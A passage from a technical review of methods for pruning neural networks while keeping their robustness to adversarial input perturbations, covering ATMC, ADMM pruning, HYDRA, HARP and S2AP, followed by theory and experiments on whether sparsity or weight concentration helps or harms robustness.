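Either limit is easy to meet alone. The first only requires keeping the k largest entries, and the second only requires rounding the entries to a few shared values. To meet both, Gui and colleagues use ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which works with two copies of the weights. The copy θ respects the limit on nonzero entries, and the copy θ′ respects the limit on different values. A third list, u, adds up the differences between them. Each round updates four things:

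1. **The images.** PGD perturbs the batch to raise the loss of the network with weights θ.
2. **θ.** A gradient step lowers the adversarial loss plus a penalty, (ρ/2) · ‖θ − θ′ + u‖², which pulls θ towards θ′ − u. The algorithm then keeps the k largest entries of θ and sets the others to zero.
3. **θ′.** The algorithm sorts the entries of θ + u into clusters and replaces each entry with the average of its cluster. One cluster always has the value zero.
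4. **u.** The algorithm adds θ − θ′ to u.

If four entries of θ are 0.02, 0.48, 0.52 and 1.10, two nonzero values are permitted and u is still zero, the third update turns the entries into 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. For the second entry, u then becomes 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.02, so the penalty in the next round pulls this entry towards 0.52, slightly past its target of 0.5, which helps the two copies converge.

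The second update still selects entries by magnitude, but training on the adversarial loss has just changed those magnitudes. A removed entry can return only if a single gradient step makes its magnitude larger than that of the smallest remaining entry.

Gui and colleagues tested ATMC on four image datasets. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The second column shows results for a network that was adversarially trained, pruned by magnitude and then adversarially fine-tuned. The third shows results for a network trained adversarially with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in W, without U and V.

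| Weights kept | Magnitude pruning | Limit on W | ATMC, 32-bit | ATMC, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.0 / 45.7 | 75.6 / 48.1 | 75.7 / 48.8 | 74.9 / 48.1 |
| 0.3% | 69.1 / 42.5 | 71.7 / 45.6 | 72.2 / 46.5 | 71.7 / 44.9 |
| 0.1% | 55.1 / 34.0 | 55.6 / 35.3 | 56.8 / 36.1 | 55.9 / 35.3 |

Most of the improvement over magnitude pruning came from training under the limit, which added 1.3 to 3.1 points of robust accuracy. The form UV + C added less than one point. It helped more in a larger network, ResNet101, with an attack budget of 4/255 and 0.08% of the weights kept. Robust accuracy there was 32.5% with magnitude pruning, 40.2% with the limit on W and 43.5% with ATMC.

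Storing 8 bits per value instead of 32 lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points in the table. Choosing the values during training helps. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, ATMC reached 40.3% robust accuracy with 0.1% of the weights kept and 8 bits per value. When Gui and colleagues instead rounded a finished 32-bit network to evenly spaced values, it reached 35.3%.

The reported sizes understate the storage a real device needs, because they count the values of the nonzero weights but not their positions. If 0.5% of the weights remain, scattered without a pattern, each position takes at least nine bits on average, more than the 8-bit value. The robustness figures come from PGD with the same settings as in training. Gui and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

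Ye and colleagues used ADMM only for pruning, so they had one constraint to meet and could leave the trained weights dense and make the second copy sparse. Each round trains the dense weights on attacked images, with a penalty that pulls them towards the sparse copy. It then adds the accumulated differences between the two copies to the dense weights and keeps the largest entries of the sum as the new sparse copy.

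The accumulated differences can let a small weight replace a larger one. In the example of weights A and B, the sparse copy has room for only one, and at first it keeps A because 2.0 is more than 0.6. The copy sets B to zero, a difference of 0.6, which the usual form of ADMM adds to B's total each round. If the adversarial loss depends strongly enough on B to keep it at 0.6 despite the penalty, the total reaches 1.8 after three rounds. B then counts as 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 and replaces A. If the loss barely depends on B, the penalty shrinks B towards zero and the total stops growing.

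The same procedure can remove larger groups of weights if it ranks the groups instead of individual weights. To prune filters, Ye and colleagues sum the squares of the weights in each filter and keep the filters with the largest sums. To prune "columns", they sum the squares of the weights at each position across all the filters in a layer and keep the positions with the largest sums, so every filter loses weights at the same positions. On CIFAR-10, with both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, pruning individual weights preserved clean and robust accuracy best, and pruning filters preserved them worst.

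### Learning a score for each weight

Sehwag and colleagues criticise ADMM pruning because it still assumes that small weights matter least. HYDRA instead ranks the weights by their learned importance scores, while the weights themselves stay fixed:

1. Keep the k weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, and run the network with only these.
2. Attack this pruned network with PGD and compute the loss on the altered images.
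3. Compute how the loss would change with each score, and update all the scores, including those of the removed weights.
4. Repeat for 20 epochs, then fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights.

In the third step, a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. HYDRA therefore computes the gradient as if each mask entry changed by the same amount as its score, an approximation known as a straight-through estimator. The gradient for a score is then the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss for that connection, so a removed weight can gain a high score even though it has no effect on the current output.

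In the example with two weights, suppose the scores start in proportion to the weights, at 1.0 for A and 0.3 for B. The mask keeps A. The attack lowers A's feature to 0.05 but leaves B's at 0.9, because no active weight uses B's feature. The gradient then raises A's score in proportion to 2.0 × 0.05 = 0.10 and B's in proportion to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If each step adds a tenth of these amounts, B overtakes A after 16 steps.

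The starting scores proved very important. HYDRA divides each weight by the largest one in its layer and multiplies the result by √(6 / fan-in), where fan-in is the number of inputs to each filter or neuron. The first mask is therefore the one magnitude pruning would choose within each layer, and the search improves on it.

Sehwag and colleagues compared this with four common ways to draw random starting scores, using VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean and robust accuracy after fine-tuning.

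| Starting scores | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled from the weights | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Random, best of four for each figure | 75.3 / 45.2 | 73.3 / 42.5 | 66.3 / 36.8 |
| No search (magnitude pruning) | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |

With random starting scores, the search did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity, so an adversarial loss does not guarantee a good mask if the starting scores are poor. At 99%, even the random start did better than magnitude pruning, which suggests that weight size becomes a poor guide to which weights to keep when most must be removed.

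The factor √(6 / fan-in) keeps the order of the weights within a layer but makes the starting scores small, so the updates can reorder the weights in fewer steps. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy before fine-tuning was 35.8% with the factor and 31.6% without it. Replacing the 6 with other even numbers from 2 to 14 gave between 33.2% and 35.7%, with no clear trend, so the exact value probably matters little.

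Sehwag and colleagues found that searching with fewer than about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, hardly improved on magnitude pruning. Five epochs of search gave a large part of the benefit, and the gains diminished after that.

To compare their method with ADMM pruning, Sehwag and colleagues started from the same trained VGG16 and used the same form of adversarial training for both. They did not use the extra training images here, so the figures are lower than in the previous table. The dense network had 79.4% clean and 44.2% robust accuracy.

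| Sparsity | ADMM pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.3 / 44.4 | 76.6 / 45.1 |
| 95% | 72.9 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 44.7 |
| 99% | 55.2 / 34.1 | 59.9 / 37.9 |

The choice of method hardly matters at 90% sparsity, where ADMM pruning also keeps all the robustness of the dense network. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.8 points higher, and it needs 20 epochs of pruning instead of 100. The gap in robust accuracy varies with the architecture and was 5.5 points for ResNet-18 but only 2.9 for ResNet-34. With ADMM pruning, MobileNet-v2, a network designed to be small, fell to 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing, while with HYDRA it kept 26.4% robust accuracy.

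Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA, which uses the adversarial loss to choose which weights to keep, removes most of the weights very close to zero, as magnitude pruning does. But it also removes some large weights and keeps smaller ones instead.

HYDRA can also use other losses. Some training methods minimise a calculated upper limit on the worst-case loss, so that the network's robustness is provable. With one of these methods, MixTrain, magnitude pruning reduced a small SVHN network to 19.6% accuracy at 95% sparsity, which is what always predicting the most common digit would achieve. At the same sparsity, HYDRA reached 53.7% provable robust accuracy, close to the dense network's 56.9%. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA also fell to 19.6%.

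### How many weights each layer keeps

HYDRA and the ADMM pruning of Ye and colleagues both remove the same share of weights from every layer. Sehwag and colleagues imposed this rule in HYDRA to stop the search from removing most of the fully connected layers, but it causes problems at extreme sparsity. The first layer of VGG16 has 1,728 weights, while some later layers have more than two million. At 99.9% sparsity, the rule leaves more than 2,000 weights in each of these large layers but fewer than two in the first layer, which all the information about the image has to pass through.

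Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, describe a method called HARP that learns the share for each layer together with the scores. Each layer gets one extra trainable number, its quota r. An S-shaped function turns the quota into the share of weights that the layer keeps:

**share kept = (1 − a) · sigmoid(r) + a**

The sigmoid is close to 0 for very negative r and close to 1 for very positive r. The minimum share, a, is a tenth of the target for the whole network, so the search can't remove a layer completely. If the target is 1%, each layer can keep from 0.1% to 100% of its weights. Within each layer, the scores determine which weights stay, much as in HYDRA.

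Keeping more weights usually lowers the loss, so HARP adds a penalty for exceeding the target size:

**max( weights kept / (target share × all weights) − 1, 0 )**

For a 99% sparse network, HARP starts by keeping 10% of the weights in every layer. The network is then ten times its target size, so the penalty is 10 − 1 = 9. The penalty falls to zero at the target size and stays at zero below it, so it does not encourage further pruning.

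HARP learns the quotas through the same approximation as the scores. It combines the gradients of all the connections in a layer and raises the layer's quota if strengthening those connections would, on the whole, lower the adversarial loss. The size penalty pushes quotas down, more strongly in large layers because the same increase in share adds more weights there.

At first the penalty has little influence, so the search mainly optimizes robustness. HARP then increases the penalty's influence step by step until the network reaches the target size, and holds it constant for the remaining epochs. In one run with VGG16, the adversarial loss rose while the network shrank, then fell. The search takes 20 epochs, and fine-tuning follows.

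Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two parts of the method separately and together by training only the layer shares, only the scores, or both. When they trained only the shares, they scored weights by size, and when they trained only the scores, they gave every layer the same share. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Network and sparsity | Layer shares only | Scores only | Both |
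|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 99% | 76.4 / 46.6 | 72.1 / 43.7 | 80.3 / 50.4 |
| VGG16, 99% | 76.2 / 46.7 | 65.1 / 39.8 | 78.5 / 48.7 |
| ResNet18, 99.9% | 41.7 / 27.5 | 57.7 / 35.9 | 64.0 / 39.4 |
| VGG16, 99.9% | 36.8 / 28.0 | 50.3 / 34.0 | 59.1 / 37.4 |

At 99% sparsity, choosing the right number of weights to keep in each layer helped these networks more than choosing which ones to keep. This agrees with the results for masks chosen before training, where a random mask with a sensible share of weights in each layer was often better than a mask from an early search. With ResNet18, the better method depended on the form of adversarial training, and the scores did slightly better under TRADES. At 99.9%, the scores mattered more in both networks, probably because a layer with so few weights left needs all of them to be useful.

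In VGG16, HARP keeps a larger share of the weights in the first six layers and the last one, and most of the weights it removes come from the large middle layers. The starting point of the search hardly affects the outcome. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried two other allocations in place of equal starting shares, robust accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

Learning what share of the weights each layer keeps does not always prevent the first layer from being left with too few. At 99.9% sparsity, Bayesian connectivity sampling, which also lets the number of connections differ between layers, left only two of the 1,728 weights in the first layer of VGG16. The network was then no more accurate than random guessing.

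HARP can prune whole channels if the penalty counts arithmetic operations instead of weights. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, ADMM pruning did about as well as HARP up to a fourfold reduction in operations, but HARP did better at tenfold and twentyfold reductions. HYDRA lost much of its accuracy even at a twofold reduction. Sehwag and colleagues had also found that robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0% when HYDRA removed half the filters of VGG16. But Piras and colleagues measured 49.3% for a ResNet18 that HYDRA had reduced to a quarter of the operations, almost the same as the dense network. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear, so it makes sense to test HYDRA on your own network before using it to remove channels.

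### Unstable masks

Methods that learn a score for each weight can be unstable at the cut-off. If the last weight kept scores 0.500 and the first weight removed scores 0.499, a tiny update can swap them. In a large network, thousands of weights may be this close to the cut-off, so tiny changes in the scores can change the mask a lot.

Such a switch can repeat, as in the example of weights A and B. Once B has overtaken A, the attack lowers B's feature to 0.65, while A's feature returns to its normal strength of 0.3. The gradient now raises B's score in proportion to 0.39 and A's in proportion to 0.60, so A catches up again. Each weight's score rises faster than the other's while it is out of the mask, because the attack doesn't target its feature. The effect should be weaker in an image network, where many weights depend on the same pixels and an attack on the active weights also disturbs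 the inputs of the removed ones.

S2AP, which Piras and colleagues published in October 2025, tries to find scores that still give a good mask after a small disturbance. It applies the idea of adversarial training to the scores:

1. Attack the images as usual, using the currently pruned network.
2. Find a small change to the scores that raises the adversarial loss, by taking one gradient step uphill.
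3. In each layer, shrink this change if its length exceeds a set fraction of the length of the layer's list of scores.
4. Compute the gradient at the changed scores and use it to update them.
5. Subtract the change again, so that only the update remains.

The fraction in the third step limits the size of the attack on the scores. Piras and colleagues used values between 0.001 and 0.0075, and set it per layer because scores in different layers can have very different sizes. The first five of the 20 search epochs run without the disturbance. The algorithm returns the mask with the lowest adversarial loss, which is not necessarily the last one. S2AP can be added to HARP, HYDRA or any other method that learns scores.

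The next table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations.

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 50.10 ± 0.21 | 47.55 ± 0.81 | 48.30 ± 0.91 |
| 90% | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 |
| 95% | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 49.50 ± 0.46 | 42.95 ± 1.38 | 44.21 ± 0.92 |
| 99% | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 |

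Every HARP gain in the table is larger than the two standard deviations added together, but no HYDRA gain is. Piras and colleagues ran the same tests with VGG16 and WideResNet-28-4, which makes 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10. S2AP was ahead in 23 of them, by 0.8 points on average and 1.3 at most. The exception was HYDRA with the WideResNet at 99% sparsity, where robust accuracy fell from 42.28% to 42.01%. Few of the gains would be convincing alone, but together they point to a small real improvement. Clean accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

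Part of this improvement may come from the fine-tuning rather than the mask, because the S2AP runs also disturb the remaining weights during fine-tuning, in the same way as they disturb the scores during the search. Piras and colleagues therefore measured the networks before fine-tuning as well. On CIFAR-10, the S2AP masks were more robust in 21 of 24 cases. For VGG16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 36.4% with HARP and from 20.5% to 29.7% with HYDRA.

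After fine-tuning, these two large gains shrank to 0.7 and 0.9 points. A hundred epochs of adversarial training can evidently make up for most of the harm done by a poor mask. S2AP should therefore be most useful to someone who can do little or no fine-tuning.

The comparison also depends on how strong the baselines are. Zhao and Wressnegger had reported 45.5% robust accuracy for HARP without S2AP on ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, more than the 43.0% that Piras and colleagues reached with S2AP under the same attack, budget and form of adversarial training. The two groups' dense networks were almost equally robust, at 49.5% and 49.4%. The older figures without S2AP are also higher than the newer ones with it for HYDRA and for VGG16 at this sparsity. The newer networks have higher clean accuracy, so they may strike a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Still, such differences between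 training runs can be larger than the effect of S2AP.

On SVHN, S2AP was ahead in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the results for the WideResNet were erratic. With HYDRA, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 31.2% to 42.4% at 99% sparsity but lowered it from 44.0% to 38.9% at 95%. With HARP at 90% sparsity, S2AP lowered robust accuracy from 34.7% to 31.0%. The baselines were erratic too, since plain HYDRA was more robust at 95% sparsity than at 90%. These swings are far larger than the standard deviations of about one point, so both the gains and the losses are weak evidence about S2AP.

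S2AP helped in 18 of 24 cases with the random networks of Fu and colleagues, in which the weights stay untrained and only the mask is learned. But at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, it reduced the robust accuracy of a random ResNet18 from 32.7% to 31.1%.

Earlier work on adversarial training had disturbed the weights instead of the scores, and Piras and colleagues also tried this during the mask search. With HARP on ResNet18 at 80% sparsity, robust accuracy before fine-tuning was 47.3% with disturbed weights, 48.9% with no disturbance and 49.6% with S2AP. Disturbing the weights was worse than no disturbance at all four sparsity levels, with both HARP and HYDRA. The weights do not change during the search, so it makes sense that protecting them is of little use there.

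It is less certain that S2AP works by making the mask more stable. Piras and colleagues measured stability as the share of mask entries that differ from the first mask of the search, and S2AP usually lowered this share. But the first mask comes from scores that still largely follow weight size, and a search that never changed this mask would count as perfectly stable. They also found that the loss has lower curvature around the final scores, which is more direct evidence that small changes to the scores do less damage.

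### Settings and signs of a bad choice

All these methods need a target size, and each has one or two settings of its own. Some bad choices are easy to recognise.

| Method | Setting | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| ATMC | Number of nonzero entries and bits per value | Another combination of the same total size is more accurate |
| ADMM pruning | Strength of the pull towards the sparse copy (ρ) | Accuracy drops sharply when the final cut removes the weights |
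| HYDRA | Size of the starting scores | The mask is little better than magnitude pruning |
| HARP | Step by which the size penalty gains influence | Too small: the network misses the target size. Too large: accuracy stays low |
| S2AP | Budget for the change to the scores | Robust accuracy before fine-tuning is no better than without S2AP |

In ADMM, ρ sets how strongly the dense weights are pulled toward the sparse copy. Given how ADMM works, if the pull is too weak, the dense weights never come close to the sparse copy, and the final cut removes weights that the network still uses. If the pull is too strong, small weights shrink before they can prove useful, and the result resembles magnitude pruning. Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.001.

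For HARP, a step of 0.01 worked well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With VGG16 at 99.9% sparsity, a step of 0.005 reached the target size later, and with 0.001 the network never reached it. A step of 1.0 shrank the network but limited how far its accuracy could recover. A missed target size is easier to detect than limited recovery, because it only requires counting the remaining weights.

S2AP's budget takes more work to set. For each network and dataset, Piras and colleagues tried six values at 90% sparsity, picked the one with the highest robust accuracy, and used it at every sparsity level. Robust accuracy typically rose as the budget increased to the best value, then fell. The best of six runs will usually look a little better than a single run even if the setting has no effect, so this selection slightly favours S2AP in the comparisons. A user should choose the value on validation images and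 keep the test images for the final measurement.

The learning rate of the search can also be too high. Sehwag and colleagues normally used 0.1 but often had to reduce it to 0.001 for provable robustness. If a pruned network gives the same answer for every image, the learning rate may be too high or a layer may have almost no weights left. Counting the remaining weights in each layer will show whether there is such a layer.

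Robust accuracy is worth measuring both before and after fine-tuning. A low value before fine-tuning points to a bad mask, which a long fine-tuning run might otherwise hide, while a fall during fine-tuning points to a problem with the training. Sehwag and colleagues saw such a fall with WideResNet-28-4 on SVHN and suspected a poor match between the learning rates for pruning and fine-tuning. Piras and colleagues pruned the same network to 90% sparsity with plain HARP, and its robust accuracy fell from 45.9% to 34.7% during fine-tuning, with a final clean accuracy of 95.0%. In a case like this, the network from before fine-tuning or from an early checkpoint is the better one.

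## Whether sparsity itself helps or harms robustness

HYDRA, HARP and S2AP are designed to remove weights from a network without making it easier to fool. Some researchers argue that removing weights makes a network harder to fool even without adversarial training, while others have found that sparsity can make a network easier to fool even with adversarial training. Both groups base their arguments on how strongly a network amplifies small changes to its input, but they mostly study different kinds of sparsity.

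### Why removing weights could help

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change to its input. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3 points, and a perturbation can shift this lead by at most 10 times its size. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the answer. If pruning lowers the Lipschitz constant and leaves the lead unchanged, this safe distance grows.

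Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, used this argument to link sparsity and robustness. They started with linear models, where the effect of sparsity depends on the attack. If the attacker can change every input value by up to ε, a small sum of absolute weights limits the damage, which favours few nonzero weights. An L2 attack instead limits the perturbation's overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The best weights against it point along the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. That difference often involves most of the inputs, so there is no particular reason to expect pruning to help.

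For deep ReLU networks, Guo and colleagues showed that if pruning removes weights at random, an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant falls as the share of removed weights grows. But according to their proof sketch, the bound falls because the neurons in the last hidden layer are more likely to all be inactive at once. When that happens, the network resists perturbations only because its output no longer depends on the image. This is extremely unlikely in a wide layer at moderate sparsity, so the theorem implies hardly any benefit there.

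*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' norms, which measure the overall size of their weights. It concludes that a network should be more robust if it has fewer nonzero weights or weights closer to zero. But the theorem only covers norms that depend on the size of the weights, not the number that are nonzero. Smaller weights also don't by themselves make a network more robust. Halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms divides the Lipschitz constant by eight, but it also divides the correct class's lead by eight, so the safe distance stays the same.

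Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, proved a related bound for reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn reward. The attacker can change each observation by up to ε before it reaches the policy. The bound is

**reward lost to the worst attack ≤ constant × L̃ × ε**

L̃ is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is at most the layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Removing a weight can't raise any factor, so the guarantee can't get worse.

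The paper's title overstates this result. Suppose a positive input x reaches the output through two neurons, with weights of 1 into both neurons and weights of 1 and −1 out of them. The two paths cancel, so the output does not change with x. Removing the weight of −1 improves the guarantee by lowering L̃ from 2 to 1.41, but it makes the network more sensitive, because the output now changes by the same amount as x.

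The theorem also holds only for fixed weights, and Pedley and colleagues note that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and raise the bound again. It covers only the reward lost to the attack, not the reward lost to pruning. In the linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.1), for example, removing the smallest weight slightly reduced the attacker's effect but lowered the clean score by more, so the score under attack got worse.

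### Tests with individual weights removed

Guo and colleagues tested four types of network without adversarial training. The sparse networks were consistently more robust against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step and is much weaker than PGD. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) point out that these tests used only one budget and one pruning method.

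Merkle and colleagues tested nine pruning methods on four networks, again without adversarial training. They attacked the networks with 40-step PGD, an L2 attack and an L0 attack, which limits how many pixels may change. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one method, iterative magnitude pruning across the whole network, using a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Sparsity | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | L2 attack, budget 20 | L0 attack, 70 pixels |
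|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 47.7 |
| 50% | 86.2 | 37.7 | 34.3 | 48.4 |
| 75% | 86.6 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 46.2 |
| 87.5% | 86.8 | 25.8 | 30.9 | 38.7 |
| 93.75% | 86.0 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 25.1 |

Clean accuracy peaks at 87.5% sparsity, where robust accuracy under PGD has already fallen by nine points. Choosing a network by clean accuracy alone would therefore select one of the less robust ones. Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images per network, so a gain of three points is about eight images. This makes the gains at 50% sparsity less certain than the losses at higher sparsity.

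*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) reports much larger gains, also without adversarial training. Its method prunes a ResNet-50 trained on several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons. The method is more likely to remove a weight that different kinds of images would push in opposite directions, and it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

Sazdar and colleagues tested the network on kinds of images it had not seen in training. On the PACS dataset, 80% sparsity raised robust accuracy under PGD from 24.4% to 46.2% at a budget of 2/255. At 8/255, the usual budget for adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was 4.4% for the dense network and 4.1% for the sparse one. On the OfficeHome dataset, the sparse network gained eight points of robust accuracy at 2/255 but lost five points of clean accuracy.

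The attacks ran for only five to ten steps and did not include AutoAttack, so part of the gain could disappear under a stronger attack. Sazdar and colleagues also didn't attack networks pruned by other methods, so their results can't show whether the robustness comes from sparsity in general or from removing these particular weights.

In adversarially trained networks, the effect of sparsity on robustness depends on the dataset. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* trained networks with ten-step PGD, pruned them once, retrained them adversarially and tested them with 100 steps at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, 10 of the 12 networks with individual weights pruned were more robust than their dense versions. A ResNet18's robust accuracy rose from 14.4% to 17.3% at 90% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, only 2 of 18 were more robust, by at most half a percentage point. The pruned networks had also trained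 for longer, which may explain part of the improvement on Tiny-ImageNet.

Another experiment in the same paper improved the robustness of a dense network. The researchers took a trained winning ticket, restored the missing weights to their initial values and trained the whole network further. The robust accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.7% to between 47.0% and 47.6%. Sparsity can't explain the gain, because the final network was dense. The paper attributes the gain to weights closer to zero, but the researchers' attempt to make large networks sparser with a penalty during training failed.

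Pedley and colleagues tested their policies on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The dense baseline already used a form of adversarial training, which penalized the policy according to how much the worst change to an observation altered its choice of action. Pruning during training raised the reward under attack to 1.1 to 1.6 times the baseline. The best sparsity was 30% to 50% for Hopper and Walker2d, and 50% to 70% for HalfCheetah. Walker2d's robustness collapsed above 50% sparsity.

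The four attacks ranged from random noise to gradient searches. The gains were smaller and less consistent against an attack that uses the policy's own value estimate to find observations with low estimated reward. Pedley and colleagues chose the best sparsity after measuring all the levels, so the gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect.

### How concentrating weight can harm

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions and stretches each by a factor called a singular value. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which the layer can lengthen any perturbation. The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it measures the layer's combined stretching across these directions.

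Two layers with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but the first amplifies an input by at most a factor of 1 and the second by at most a factor of 2. If an input of length 1 lies equally along all four singular directions, 0.5 in each, both layers produce an output of length 1. An attacker who adds a perturbation of length 0.1 in the best direction changes the first layer's output by 0.1 and the second's by 0.2.

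The second layer is attractive for compression because eight numbers are enough to store it, rather than sixteen. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied this conflict. They call a layer compressible if a few neurons or singular values dominate it, whether or not anyone has pruned it yet. For singular values, their bound is

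**largest amplification ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) · (√h / k) · F**

Here F is the Frobenius norm, h is the number of singular values, and k is the number that count as dominant. The others make up a share r of the sum of all singular values. The spread s measures how unequal the dominant values are. For example, s is 0.3 if the smallest is 70% of the largest. A smaller k or a larger s raises the bound.

For (1, 1, 1, 1), with k = 4 and r = s = 0, the bound is 2/4 · 2 = 1, which is exact. For (2, 0, 0, 0), with k = 1, the bound is 4, twice the true value. Barsbey and colleagues also give a lower bound, because a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the amplification rises. If r = 0, the amplification is at least F/√k, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. For a single layer with a fixed Frobenius norm, concentration therefore forces the amplification up.

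Neurons behave similarly when the attacker can change every input value by a fixed amount. The largest amplification is then the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. The table compares three layers, each with four inputs, four neurons and a Frobenius norm of 2.

| Weights | Sparsity | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0% | 2 |
| Four weights of 1, one per neuron | 75% | 1 |
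| Four weights of 1, all in one neuron | 75% | 4 |

At the same sparsity, the amplification can be half or double that of the dense layer, depending on where the remaining weights are. Barsbey and colleagues' bound for neurons includes both effects, rising when fewer neurons dominate a layer and falling when fewer weights dominate each neuron.

Barsbey and colleagues extend this to a whole network by multiplying the bounds of the layers and correcting for alignment between them. If the strong output direction of one layer is not aligned with the strong input direction of the next, the perturbation shrinks again. The result is an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss. In a small digit classifier, the bound was about ten times the actual rise, but the two were closely correlated (0.947) across networks of different rank. The bound can therefore help to rank similar networks,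 but not to predict how robust any one of them is. They have no matching lower bound for a whole network.

Barsbey and colleagues summarise related findings from two other groups. Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* that low-rank layers, which have only a few nonzero singular values, can make a network more sensitive. Their constraints counter this by keeping the nonzero singular values close to equal. If a layer has a Frobenius norm of 2 and two nonzero singular values, each is 1.41 if they are equal, but the larger can approach 2 if they are not.

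Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness but very high sparsity harms it. They attribute the harm to the condition number of a layer's weight matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The higher this ratio, the more a perturbation can grow relative to the image. Removing a single weight can raise the ratio, so extreme sparsity can be harmful even when pruning removes weights individually. For example, a layer with rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) has two singular values of 1.12, so its condition number is 1. Setting the −0.5 to zero changes them to 1.28 and 0.78, which raises the condition number to 1.64.

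### Experiments with compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks to be more or less compressible and then attacked them. They added a penalty to the loss to concentrate weight in a few neurons or filters, and built each layer as a product of two smaller matrices to concentrate the singular values. They mostly attacked the networks before pruning them, so the results show the effect of concentration rather than pruning. They mainly used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

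In both fully connected networks and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as the networks became more compressible. Repeating the ResNet18 tests with AutoAttack gave the same pattern. The effect was also large in a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, fine-tuned on the SVHN house numbers. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 38.4% without the penalty and 8.3% with the strongest penalty, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%.

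The attacks did use the dominant directions. In one compressible network, PGD settled on the leading direction within six steps. An attack that could only query the network's outputs also found this direction, but needed about 200 steps.

Barsbey and colleagues repeated the experiment with PGD training at 8/255, using altered images for half of each batch. This training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones still trailed the others by about the same proportion as before.

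ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and frozen, then given a new final layer trained on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the frozen network was, the less robust the new classifier was, as the mechanism predicts, because the frozen layers amplify a perturbation before it reaches the new layer.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. Barsbey and colleagues compared two ways to make a network more sensitive. Raising the Frobenius norm of the layers made it more vulnerable only to ordinary attacks, while concentrating weight in a few neurons made it more vulnerable to universal ones too. A dominant neuron amplifies the same pattern whatever the image, so an attacker can reuse that pattern. In the reverse experiment, training against universal perturbations made the dominant filters more equal.

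They then pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, a compressible one trained with the penalty and an ordinary one trained without it. The compressible network did not match the unpruned ordinary network's clean or robust accuracy at any pruning level. But when many filters were removed, the ordinary network lost most of its accuracy and the compressible one did considerably better. The penalty therefore harms a network that stays dense, but is useful if many filters will be removed.

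Barsbey and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning introduced a separate weakness. As they removed more filters, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even with adversarial fine-tuning.

They tested two remedies for filter pruning:

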